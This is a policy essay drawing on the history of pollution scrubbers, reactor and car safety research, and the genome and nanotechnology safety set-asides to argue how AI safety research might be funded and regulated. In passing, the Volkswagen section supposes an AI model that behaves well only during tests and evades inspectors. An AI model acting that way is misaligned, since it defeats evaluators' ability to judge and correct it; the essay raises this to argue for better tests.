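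Two well-known cases can't show how often technology forcing works. Carmakers in 1970 had to develop and mass-produce a device whose principle chemists already understood, but biofuel producers still had to find an affordable process. Requiring an AI agent to resist known attacks is closer to the carmakers' task, while requiring it never to deceive anyone is closer to the biofuel producers' task or even further from a known solution.

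### How AI safety differs

Since the 1990 law, large American power stations have had to record their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously. A regulator can therefore charge for each ton or check a limit without understanding how the plant controls its emissions. No instrument measures how far an AI model's aims differ from what its developer intended. Economic models of pollution policy assume that emissions can be measured, so they understate the value of research that makes a rule possible. This strengthens the case for funding research, but mainly into test methods, and only for faults that nobody can yet measure. Where a good test exists, the lesson from scrubbers applies more directly.

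Measurement can also fail after a rule is in place. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Investigators discovered this by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI model that behaves well only during tests would be harder to catch, because an inspector might see the bad behaviour and not recognise it. Research on tests therefore has to continue after the rule takes effect.

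Climate change and AI also differ in timing. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, and one more ton does little extra harm, so the best carbon tax in Popp's model can start low and rise slowly. Governments can watch the results and adjust. A serious AI accident might happen within days, with no smaller accidents beforehand to learn from. That makes waiting for research to produce results even less attractive than it is in Fischer and Newell's model.

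The risk of sudden harm favours limits on dangerous AI releases over taxes or liability. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits are better than prices when a small error in the amount of pollution could cause much greater harm. A price would also work poorly on a developer whose possible damages exceed its assets. Sudden harm favours early research too, because a safeguard against catastrophe may have to work the first time. Scrubbers, by contrast, became cheap through 20 years of use, including years of breakdowns that power companies could survive.

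How long public support has to last depends mostly on whether people will buy the finished technology. A solar panel produces electricity that people will buy even if they care nothing about the climate. Many AI safety methods are more like scrubbers, which produce no electricity and use some of what a power plant generates. Acemoglu and colleagues considered a version of their model in which research can only reduce pollution from existing machines, not replace them. In that version, subsidies could still prevent disaster, but they had to be permanent and slowed economic growth.

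The case for rules over grants is stronger for safety methods of this kind, because developers would otherwise have little reason to keep paying for them. A temporary grant could be enough for methods that make a product more reliable, since customers may demand those once they work.

The same model gives some support to funding different AI designs, such as LawZero's. Today's leading systems have had far more money and talent, and each new one builds on the last. If a safer design could eventually do the same jobs equally well, an early subsidy might help it catch up, and waiting would widen the gap. But nobody knows whether such a design can compete. The simulations start with a clean technology that already works and needs improvement, whereas researchers have yet to show that a safer AI design would work at the scale of a frontier model.

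## Safety research for nuclear reactors and cars

Power companies could learn from scrubber breakdowns because they did little harm. Nobody could let a full-sized nuclear reactor melt to see what would happen, so reactor safety depended far more on small experiments and calculations. The US government paid for much of that research and also licensed the reactors, at first through an agency whose job included persuading companies to build them.

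### A regulator that promoted reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make nuclear weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) concludes that one agency could not do all three well. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

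The conflict showed almost immediately. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's outside safety advisers said they had too little information to be sure it would be safe there. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC kept their report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settled the safety questions before running the reactor. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

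Congressional staff considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because the agency would struggle to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work, a problem AI institutes also have today. Congress instead made the safety advisers' reports public in 1957.

### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. Engineers were confident that the containment building around a small reactor would hold even if the fuel melted. But utilities began ordering much bigger reactors, and in 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded that melted fuel might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which researchers had barely tested.

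The AEC had been planning a test reactor for such accidents, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), since the early 1960s. Poor management and design changes delayed the project, and the AEC diverted money from it to a new type of reactor it was keen to develop. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model reactor with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the cooling water from reaching the core, and that water flowed out of the broken pipe instead. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected it, and it cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict what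 would happen in such an accident.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it drafted new requirements, and did not tell its congressional overseers. It was under pressure to license reactors faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the new reactor type. In June 1971 the AEC published interim limits that forced some plants to run at lower power. Critics called the limits vague, and the AEC agreed to public hearings.

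The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories, including Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge, testified that the interim limits might not be strict enough. The final rule tightened them slightly. It capped the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and required companies to use cautious assumptions when calculating it.

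In this dispute, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used public money to fund the research behind the warning, but delayed releasing it because the agency also had an interest in building reactors. The researchers had no right to publish. Outsiders could question them under oath only because the AEC needed a rule that would withstand public criticism.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It moved the promotion of nuclear power and the national laboratories to what later became the Department of Energy, and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also gave the NRC a research office so that it could check companies' claims itself. The separation was incomplete, because the NRC still bought much of its research from the national laboratories.

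### How test results changed the rule

LOFT opened in 1976, about 14 years after the AEC had planned it. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor, roughly one-fiftieth of commercial scale, in which researchers could simulate broken pipes. The NRC ran 36 experiments there up to 1982, according to the OECD LOFT Project (1990).

Results from the early tests, which used no nuclear fuel, already bore directly on regulation. A letter in the NRC's files lists the paragraphs of the cooling rule to which they applied. In the large-break tests with nuclear fuel, the fuel stayed far cooler than licensing calculations predicted. For the May 1979 test, one calculation overestimated the peak temperature by about 575°C, while the most accurate was within about 5°C, according to the NRC's report on the experiment.

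This was partly because water briefly wetted and cooled the fuel early in the accident. In *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, Leach and Linebarger thought a commercial reactor would probably benefit in the same way. Others expected the effect to matter much less in a full-sized core, and British researchers later designed a test to minimise it. AI researchers have the same difficulty when they try a method on a small model and must guess whether it will work on a frontier one.

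In 1988 the NRC changed its rule to let companies use realistic calculations instead of the cautious ones from 1974, provided they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying below the temperature limit. The Federal Register (1988) estimated the saving at between $18m and $127m for a plant that could raise its power by 5%. LOFT had cost $50m a year to run, so even at the bottom of that range, the savings from three such plants would have roughly covered a year of its running costs.

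One critic objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that the margins had made sense when engineers knew little, and that companies could now spend the money on more serious risks. But the research also showed that one approved formula sometimes overestimated cooling. The NRC removed the formula from its list but let plants with existing approval keep using it, because their calculations were cautious overall.

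The best-known reactor safety research programme led regulators to relax a rule. Regulators should drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and the prospect of looser rules gives companies a reason to support research. An AI developer might accept a strict limit more readily if it knew that regulators could later loosen it in response to good evidence.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a severe accident. His team broke each accident into steps and multiplied the probabilities. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, both will happen together about once in 100,000 years. If whatever breaks the pipe also disables the cooling, both could happen once in 1,000 years. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant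 in Alabama in March 1975 showed why independence matters. A technician looking for air leaks with a candle set cables on fire, and the fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

In his final report, published that October, Rasmussen estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. He judged the risk to the public to be far smaller than the risk from fires or dam failures. Reviewers praised the method but thought he had understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the report's summary.

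Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total, so on Rasmussen's estimate the chance of a melted core was about 2.5%. One accident couldn't disprove his figure, but it made the estimate look optimistic.

The accident at Three Mile Island also showed that the NRC had overlooked the report's most useful finding, that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break officials had focused on. A valve stuck open and the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators turned it down because they misunderstood what was happening. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had passed on the lesson.

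LOFT's researchers then switched to studying small leaks and combinations of failures, and the NRC tightened operator training and set up an office to study incidents. The NRC took much longer to use Rasmussen's method throughout its work. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the inspection system introduced in 2000 as the NRC's first comprehensive approach based on risk and performance.

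### The cap on liability

In the 1950s private insurers offered up to $60m of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. Power companies still thought it too little. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500m of government cover to $60m of private insurance and limited the industry's total liability for one accident to the combined $560m. Its co-author, Senator Clinton Anderson, chose the $500m fairly arbitrarily. The cap was about 8% of the $7bn of property damage that government researchers had estimated that year for the worst possible accident.

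Critics argue that a company with capped liability has less reason to prevent the largest accidents. A federal district court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in 1978, noting that the licensing rules applied regardless of the cap and that an accident would ruin the owner's plant. The Three Mile Island accident supports the second point, since cleaning up the reactor cost about $1bn, while insurers paid around $71m for outsiders' claims and legal costs.

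The cap may also have been too small a benefit to affect everyday decisions. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued it at about $600,000 a year for each reactor, and a large reactor can lose more revenue than that in a single day when it is shut down. But this estimate depends on the kind of accident probabilities that Rasmussen's critics doubted. Economists also can't compare reactors that had the cap with similar ones that didn't, because all American commercial reactors have had it.

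Congress changed the incentive in 1975 by making the industry take over the government's share of accident cover. If damage from an accident exceeds the owner's insurance, every reactor operator must now contribute, with a limit of just over $150m per reactor. This brings the total cover to around $16bn and gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other plants, especially the worst-run ones.

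A similar cap for AI developers would be riskier. A reactor accident destroys an asset worth billions to its owner, but a developer whose model harms outsiders keeps its computers and staff and can often continue selling the model.

### What the industry built for itself

Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect each reactor, and INPO shows the chief executives how their plants compare. The results stay confidential. The companies also created a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and bases its premiums partly on INPO's ratings.

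Utilities also paid for research through the Electric Power Research Institute, which opened a centre to analyse the accident and share the lessons. The EPRI Journal (1980) explained those lessons with help from more than a dozen of the centre's staff.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably contributed to these improvements, but so did stricter Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules and the profit from running plants without interruption.

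INPO's influence also depended on the regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors, and the chief executive left. Frontier AI developers have a shared research fund and an industry forum, but neither inspects its members as INPO does or has the backing of a regulator that can shut them down.

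### Fees from licence holders

Since the early 1990s Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. They pay more than $5m a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges when the NRC reviews their applications. The fees help fund the NRC's research office, so they are a working example of the levies some people propose for AI.

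The companies can't withhold money from research they dislike, because their fees go to the Treasury and Congress sets the NRC's budget. But they can lobby Congress to cut the budget, and a 2019 law limits the annual charge for operating reactors. Congress can also base the budget on bad forecasts. The Energy Innovation Reform Project notes that Congress raised it by two thirds in the 2000s to prepare for a wave of new reactors that didn't arrive.

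A research fund with fewer payers also depends more on each one. If 100 reactors share a $50m research budget, each pays $500,000. If 20 of them close, the rest must each pay $625,000 or the regulator must do less research. If five AI developers shared a budget of the same size, each would pay $10m. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but if one of the five moved abroad or persuaded Congress to exempt it, the fund would lose a fifth of its income.

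### Crash research before 1966

For years American officials and carmakers blamed road deaths mainly on drivers. Researchers at Cornell University, led at first by the engineer Hugh DeHaven, studied what killed people during a crash. The armed forces and the Public Health Service paid for much of their work on cars, and Ford and Chrysler later contributed.

The Cornell team collected police and medical reports and matched injuries to the parts of the car that caused them. They found that people thrown out of a car were about five times as likely to die as those who stayed inside, and that steering columns and hard dashboards caused many of the other deaths. Colonel John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, tested what a body could survive by riding rocket sleds himself. Researchers at Wayne State University used corpses to measure how hard a blow the skull could take.

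Carmakers acted on some of this research without a law requiring it. They fitted stronger door latches from the mid-1950s, and by 1964 most new American cars had lap belts in front. They sold many other safety features as extras or left them out.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. Officials had less than five months to issue the first ones and had to start from existing standards. They met the deadline in January 1967 with 20 standards, including ones for seat belts, windscreens and steering columns that collapse instead of impaling the driver. Most applied to cars built from 1968. Officials could work that quickly because researchers had spent more than a decade studying how people were injured in crashes.

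Later standards took longer when the tests weren't ready. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could require airbags before carmakers had perfected them. But the court blocked the rule because officials had described the crash-test dummy too loosely, so two laboratories might get different results from the same car. More research on dummies solved that problem, but political and legal disputes continued, and airbags weren't required in all new cars until the late 1990s.

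### Published crash-test ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, began publishing crash-test results in 1979. It ran the frontal test at 35 miles an hour, compared with 30 for the legal standard, so the car had about 36% more energy at impact. Carmakers didn't have to pass, but buyers could compare models. The results became easier to understand when the agency introduced five-star ratings in 1993, according to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*.

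A 1994 study by the agency found that the ratings corresponded to outcomes in real crashes. In head-on collisions between two cars, a belted driver in the car with the better score was typically 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the other car.

Carmakers learned to design for crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had scored well on the driver's side, and only one earned the top rating. The institute found this weakness and started rating passenger protection too because it could change its test without waiting for a new law, a freedom that AI testers will also need.

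### How many lives

NHTSA has estimated the effect several times. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, the statistician Charles Kahane used the national database of fatal crashes and the agency's earlier studies of how well each device works. If a device prevents a share e of deaths and D people die despite having it, D / (1 − e) would have died without it. Seat belts prevent roughly 45% of deaths in cars, so if 55 people die wearing one, about 100 would have died without belts, and belts saved about 45.

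Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimate comes from Kahane's model, which removes the technologies one at a time to avoid counting the same life twice. NHTSA's newer estimate is over 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The seven extra years probably explain most of the increase. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the total benefit at $17.3 trillion and the cost at about $1 trillion.

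These figures measure the effects of the devices, and the standards weren't responsible for all of them. Kahane included devices that carmakers fitted before any standard required them, and some companies would have added others without a standard. Kahane also assumed that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars made drivers take more risks, although later studies generally found a smaller effect than he did. The journalist Christopher Jensen quotes NHTSA's admission that no database can produce an exact count. But the benefits are 17 times the costs, so the standards would have been worthwhile even if they produced only a tenth of those benefits.

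Installing a safety device wasn't always enough, because people also had to use it. In 1983, 15 years after the seat belt standard took effect, only about 14% of drivers wore a belt. States then began to require people to wear belts, and by 2012 the figure was 86%. A developer could likewise install a monitor for its AI agents but let staff ignore the alarms.

### From findings to action

The delay between a discovery and its use had little to do with the quality of the research.

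| Finding | First good evidence | Official response | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People thrown from cars are likelier to die | Mid-1950s | Standards for cars built from 1968 | The 1966 law |
| Emergency coolant may miss the core | 1970–71 | Interim limits in June 1971 | Fear that a dispute would delay licences |
| Small leaks and human error cause much of the risk | 1975 | New training and research from 1979 | Three Mile Island |
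| Licensing calculations are far too cautious | 1978–79 | New rule in 1988 | Years of further tests and the prospect of savings |

A research office inside a regulator helps most if officials must respond to its findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had one in 1979 and still missed the importance of small leaks. A government could require its AI regulator to publish a reply to each serious finding within, say, 60 days, explaining what it will change or why it won't change anything.

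The AEC's history also suggests a risk in placing an AI institute inside a department that promotes the industry. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology companies, and it has stopped publishing its assessments of models. The government may have good reasons for not publishing them, but the AEC also believed it had good reasons to withhold its cooling results.

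An independent regulator can still make bad decisions. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, partly because stricter rules and delays had made them expensive. They burned coal instead, and the air pollution killed people. In 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it counted the harm from models it approved but ignored the benefits of those it held back.

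Reactors and cars change more slowly than AI. Researchers at LOFT could spend years on one type of reactor because dozens of similar plants would run for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before researchers have finished building a test for it. Car researchers could learn from tens of thousands of deaths a year. Common faults in AI products may provide similar evidence if developers report them. Researchers studying a rare AI catastrophe would, like Rasmussen, have few past accidents to learn from, and they would lack his knowledge of how the machine's parts worked.

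## Research set-asides in genomics and nanotechnology

The US government funded research on the risks of genomics and nanotechnology while promoting both. These two programmes are the closest precedents for a law reserving a fixed share of public AI research money for safety. No regulator had a duty to act on the findings, whereas regulators paid for much of the research on reactors and cars and could turn the results into rules.

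### How the genome programme began

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced human DNA. Its American planners expected it to cost about $3bn. They also knew that genetic information could be used against people. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover someone who carried a gene for a disease but wasn't yet ill.

James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference in October 1988 that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The Energy Department, the other American partner, followed after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications became known as ELSI.

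NIH first set aside 3% of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications and raised the share to 5% in 1991, while the Energy Department stayed at 3%, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). In 1993 Congress required NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" on this research. The sum grew from $1.57m in 1990 to $18.9m in 2016 and $23.5m in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

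NIH has treated the 1993 law's minimum almost as a target. From 2018 to 2021, the share stayed between 5.1% and 5.4% of the money for outside researchers. The Energy Department eventually closed its smaller programme, which the law didn't cover. This suggests the legal minimum protected the NIH money, although the department also had less reason to study human genetics once the project was finished.

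### What the money bought

Most of the money went to university researchers who proposed their own projects. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995) lists early grants including $969,513 for ethical and legal issues in the spread of genetic tests, $518,097 for the effects of a complete genome map on insurance, and $206,104 for a study of heredity in American popular culture. The programme also paid for conferences, teaching materials and, later, research centres and training.

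Its most practical early project concerned cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. Carriers, who have one faulty copy of the gene, are healthy but can have children with the disease, and a new test could identify many of them. In April 1991 NIH invited proposals to study how to offer the test without frightening or stigmatising people. Eight institutions shared $1m and started work in 1992. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and detected 90% to 95% of carriers, and much of the argument about using it had died down. The studies could still help doctors counsel patients, but they came too late to influence the policy debate.

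Hanna, a science policy consultant, thought the programme's main fault was that nobody was responsible for turning its research into policy. Grant holders published in academic journals, and the staff were too busy running grants to write policy papers. A House committee had reached a similar view in 1992 and called for an independent commission.

The programme had a working group of outside experts whose recommendations were not binding. In 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, for three changes to its disability rules to protect workers from genetic discrimination. The final rules included none of them, and a review in 1992 would have judged the group's advice a complete failure. In 1995, however, the EEOC issued guidance that extended disability protection to some people with a genetic risk of illness.

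### Critics paid by the project

Some of the project's leaders seem to have viewed ELSI partly as protection from criticism. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as saying, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group, claimed he had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". That remark is second-hand, and people who had worked with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the research.

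The working group's independence also had limits. Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, vetoed its plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned in February 1996, complaining that Collins's centre was interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

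Later that year an outside review recommended splitting up the group's duties. The group's remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the programme had lost the part that drafted policy. Other government committees took over some of that work. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group.

*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises a broader objection from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He argued that ELSI spent too much effort on the later effects of genetic research and too little on influencing the research itself, and that a programme inside the project couldn't be a truly independent critic. The paper still recommends a 5% set-aside within research on large-scale climate interventions, provided the researchers it funds are independent.

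### The 2008 law against genetic discrimination

Supporters often credit ELSI with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. Dolan and colleagues list the law among the programme's concrete results but don't trace how the research led to it. The programme funds the centre where Dolan works.

The best evidence for a link concerns health insurance. A task force set up by the working group published recommendations in 1993, and the Clinton administration included them in its failed health care bill. In 1995 the working group and a national breast cancer initiative proposed limits on insurers in a *Science* paper whose authors included Andrews and Collins. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill on the subject that December. A 1996 law, narrower than the proposals in *Science*, stopped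 group health plans from treating a genetic risk as an existing illness. Later versions of Slaughter's bill led to the 2008 Act.

But Congress had other reasons to act. Members were already worried about insurers and employers when they first debated the genome project, and Wisconsin restricted health insurers' use of genetic tests in 1991. The Act's findings mention compulsory sterilisation laws, past screening for sickle-cell disease, and a court case over secret medical tests on workers at the Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

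ELSI is an even weaker explanation for the law's timing. The Senate passed versions of the bill without opposition in 2003 and 2005, but business groups objected and the House didn't vote on either. The bill became law only after control of the House changed. By then the working group had ended more than ten years earlier.

ELSI therefore probably influenced the law's content, but there is little evidence that Congress would have done nothing without it. The working group's influence is also clearer than that of the research grants, which received the 5%. NIH and the Energy Department paid for the working group from their administrative budgets, so a government that copied only the 5% would leave the working group out.

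The grants may still have helped by training people who could later advise Congress. Dolan and colleagues argue that before ELSI there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology. They also credit the programme with better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. NIH and other research bodies could adopt those changes themselves, which may be why ELSI influenced research practice more easily than national law.

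### Spending on nanotechnology safety

Nanotechnology uses materials about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Materials this small can behave in new ways. For example, copper becomes transparent, and some particles can enter living cells. Researchers worried that workers might inhale carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders that make materials stronger.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in fiscal 2001, coordinates the research of more than 20 federal agencies. A 2003 law required it to address environmental and other social concerns but set no minimum share of funding for safety. The initiative has no research money of its own and can't order an agency to study anything, according to *Nanotechnology* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

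The table's last column leaves out projects that GAO's auditors didn't accept as mainly about risk. The figures come from the 2008 audit, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), the National Nanotechnology Initiative and the Congressional Research Service (2016).

| Fiscal year | Reported safety research | All nanotechnology research | Reported share | Share after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7m | $1.3bn | 3% | About 2% |
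| 2008 (projected) | $59m | $1.4bn | 4% | Not audited |
| 2010 | $90m | $1.9bn | 5% | About 4% |
| 2016 | About $100m | $1.4bn | 7% | Not audited |

The share of nanotechnology funding spent on safety rose without a legal minimum, while Congress was pressing for more. The senators who requested the first audit wrote that they were "extremely concerned" about the attention and money safety was getting, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*. Between 2010 and 2016, safety spending grew slightly while total nanotechnology spending fell by a quarter. If safety had received exactly 5% of the total, its budget would have fallen from about $96m to $72m.

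### What counted as safety research

In its first audit, GAO examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in 2006. It found that 22, costing about $6.5m, were mainly about something else. Several aimed to use nanotechnology to filter water or clean up polluted soil, and two were developing sensors for toxic gases. These projects might protect people from other dangers, but they wouldn't show whether nanomaterials were dangerous.

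The agencies don't seem to have been trying to mislead Congress. Until 2004 they could report such work under environmental improvement. The government then removed that category, and officials put the projects under safety because no other category fitted better. GAO asked the White House science office for clearer instructions.

Four years later the agencies still had none. GAO found that 43 of the 236 projects reported for 2010, costing $15.5m, were not clearly about risk. The National Science Foundation had reported 20 of the 43. It told the auditors that it counted projects with some relevance to safety, although the official definition covered only research directed mainly at risk.

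Much of the disagreement about American spending on nanotechnology safety research was over which projects to count. A non-profit project at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars used a stricter test and counted only about $13m of research in 2006 as highly relevant to risk, roughly a third of the official figure. It concluded that European governments were spending more. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010) reported $254m of American safety research from 2005 to 2009 and claimed that this exceeded the spending of all other countries combined.

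The initiative later reported more than $1bn of safety spending from 2006 to 2015, but its annual figures add up to only about $800m, assuming it spent about $100m a year from 2011. The larger total probably uses a wider definition of safety spending.

The official figures also left out some useful work. The Food and Drug Administration had run 15 studies of nanomaterials in products it regulates, but these weren't counted because the agency had no separate research budget. NIH's research on using nanomaterials to deliver drugs also produced information about their toxicity, but NIH didn't report it as safety research because its main purpose was medical.

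### Two reviews by the National Research Council

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the initiative's safety plan in 2008. It concluded that the plan wasn't really a research strategy, because it had no clear goals, no way to measure progress and no one accountable for results. The reviewers also thought the government had overstated how much safety research it was doing, partly by counting projects on medical uses of nanotechnology.

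GAO's first audit gives an example of the weak coordination. Officials ranked five research needs on nanomaterials in the environment. Of the 25 projects on that subject in 2006, three addressed the top-ranked need and 11 addressed the fourth. GAO still thought the process for choosing priorities was reasonable, and noted that agencies had started these projects before the rankings existed.

In 2012 the National Research Council published its own research strategy. It found little progress on some important subjects, including the effects of swallowing nanomaterials. It also recommended separating the management of safety research from the promotion of nanotechnology and giving someone authority over the safety budget. The initiative had published a new safety plan in 2011. Most of the outside experts who answered GAO's questionnaire considered the plan at least somewhat effective, but GAO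 found that even the new plan had no performance targets or estimates of research costs.

### What regulators did with the findings

The clearest practical results concerned workplaces. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research and advisory agency, studied how nanomaterials affect the lungs. In 2013 it recommended that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air, compared with the general federal limit of 5,000 micrograms for fine dust.

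The institute can't enforce its recommendations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can set binding limits, but it appears never to have set one for carbon nanotubes. OSHA has told employers about the institute's recommendation, but a company that ignores it doesn't automatically break the law.

The EPA began with a voluntary reporting scheme in 2008. By the end of that year, 29 companies had provided information on 123 materials, and only four had agreed to take part in more detailed work. The EPA estimated that companies had left about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale unreported. It restricted some carbon nanotubes from 2010. In 2017 it required companies to report what they already knew about many existing nanomaterials, but not to run new tests.

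Some of this was a sensible response to uncertainty, because one nanomaterial may be much more dangerous than another. Regulators also needed better test methods. As recently as 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and NIST were planning joint work on detecting nanomaterials and testing their effects. But the agencies that funded most of the research couldn't make rules, and regulators didn't have to explain why they hadn't acted on its findings.

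### How the two programmes compare

| | Genome ethics | Nanotechnology safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the research | Mostly researchers, on topics set by the genome project | Each agency separately |
| Protection for the money | Legal minimum of 5% at NIH from 1993 | No minimum, but pressure from Congress |
| Who could act on the results | Research bodies on their own practices, but only Congress and regulators on discrimination | Regulators, with no duty to respond |
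| How supporters judged success | Publications, trained researchers and laws it may have influenced | Mainly money spent |

The legal minimum gave ELSI a steady budget for decades but left its critics dependent on the genome project's managers. Nanotechnology safety had less legal protection but got a larger share by 2016. Its closer connection to regulators also produced some practical results, especially for workers. Nobody knows how much harm either programme's research prevented, because there is no example of the same technology developing without it.

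### A fixed safety share for AI

If Congress reserved 5% of the $3.3bn that American civilian agencies spent on AI research in fiscal 2025, safety research would get $165m a year. That is 11 times what NIST's model-testing centre could spend in fiscal 2026. That would be useful, but there is no strong reason to choose 5%. Watson doesn't seem to have based his figure on any estimate of how much research was needed. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the working group after Andrews, suggested splitting the genome money 50:50.

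A share of public AI spending is also a poor guide to how much safety research AI needs. The Human Genome Project was producing much of the information that worried people, so its ethics budget grew along with the research that caused the concern. But private companies build the most capable AI models. If Congress cut public AI research to the $2.2bn that the president requested for 2026, the 5% share would fall to $110m even if those companies were making more dangerous models. A minimum dollar amount alongside the percentage would prevent that.

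Relabelling would probably be worse than it was in nanotechnology, because agencies would have a legal quota to meet. If auditors rejected about 17% of the spending, as they did for 2010, $28m of the $165m would not be for safety. An agency might count a project that uses AI to defend computer networks, much as the National Science Foundation counted water filters. The British funding package of October 2026 raised the same problem.

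Congress could count toward an AI safety set-aside only projects whose main purpose is to study or reduce the risks of AI systems. Agencies could count part of a mixed project if its safety work had a separate budget. Congress could also require agencies to publish a list of the projects and their costs. GAO checked the nanotechnology projects by reading summaries and grant applications, so an annual audit wouldn't have to be expensive. A strict rule would still miss useful findings from other research, as it did with NIH's work on drug delivery, but that is better than letting agencies fill the set-aside with anything relevant.

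Congress would also have to decide who controls the money. NIST and the National Science Foundation know the research community well, but they also promote American technology. An independent board could choose the projects and publish the results without permission from the agencies that fund AI development. That would address Kitcher's objection, though the board would still depend on Congress for its budget.

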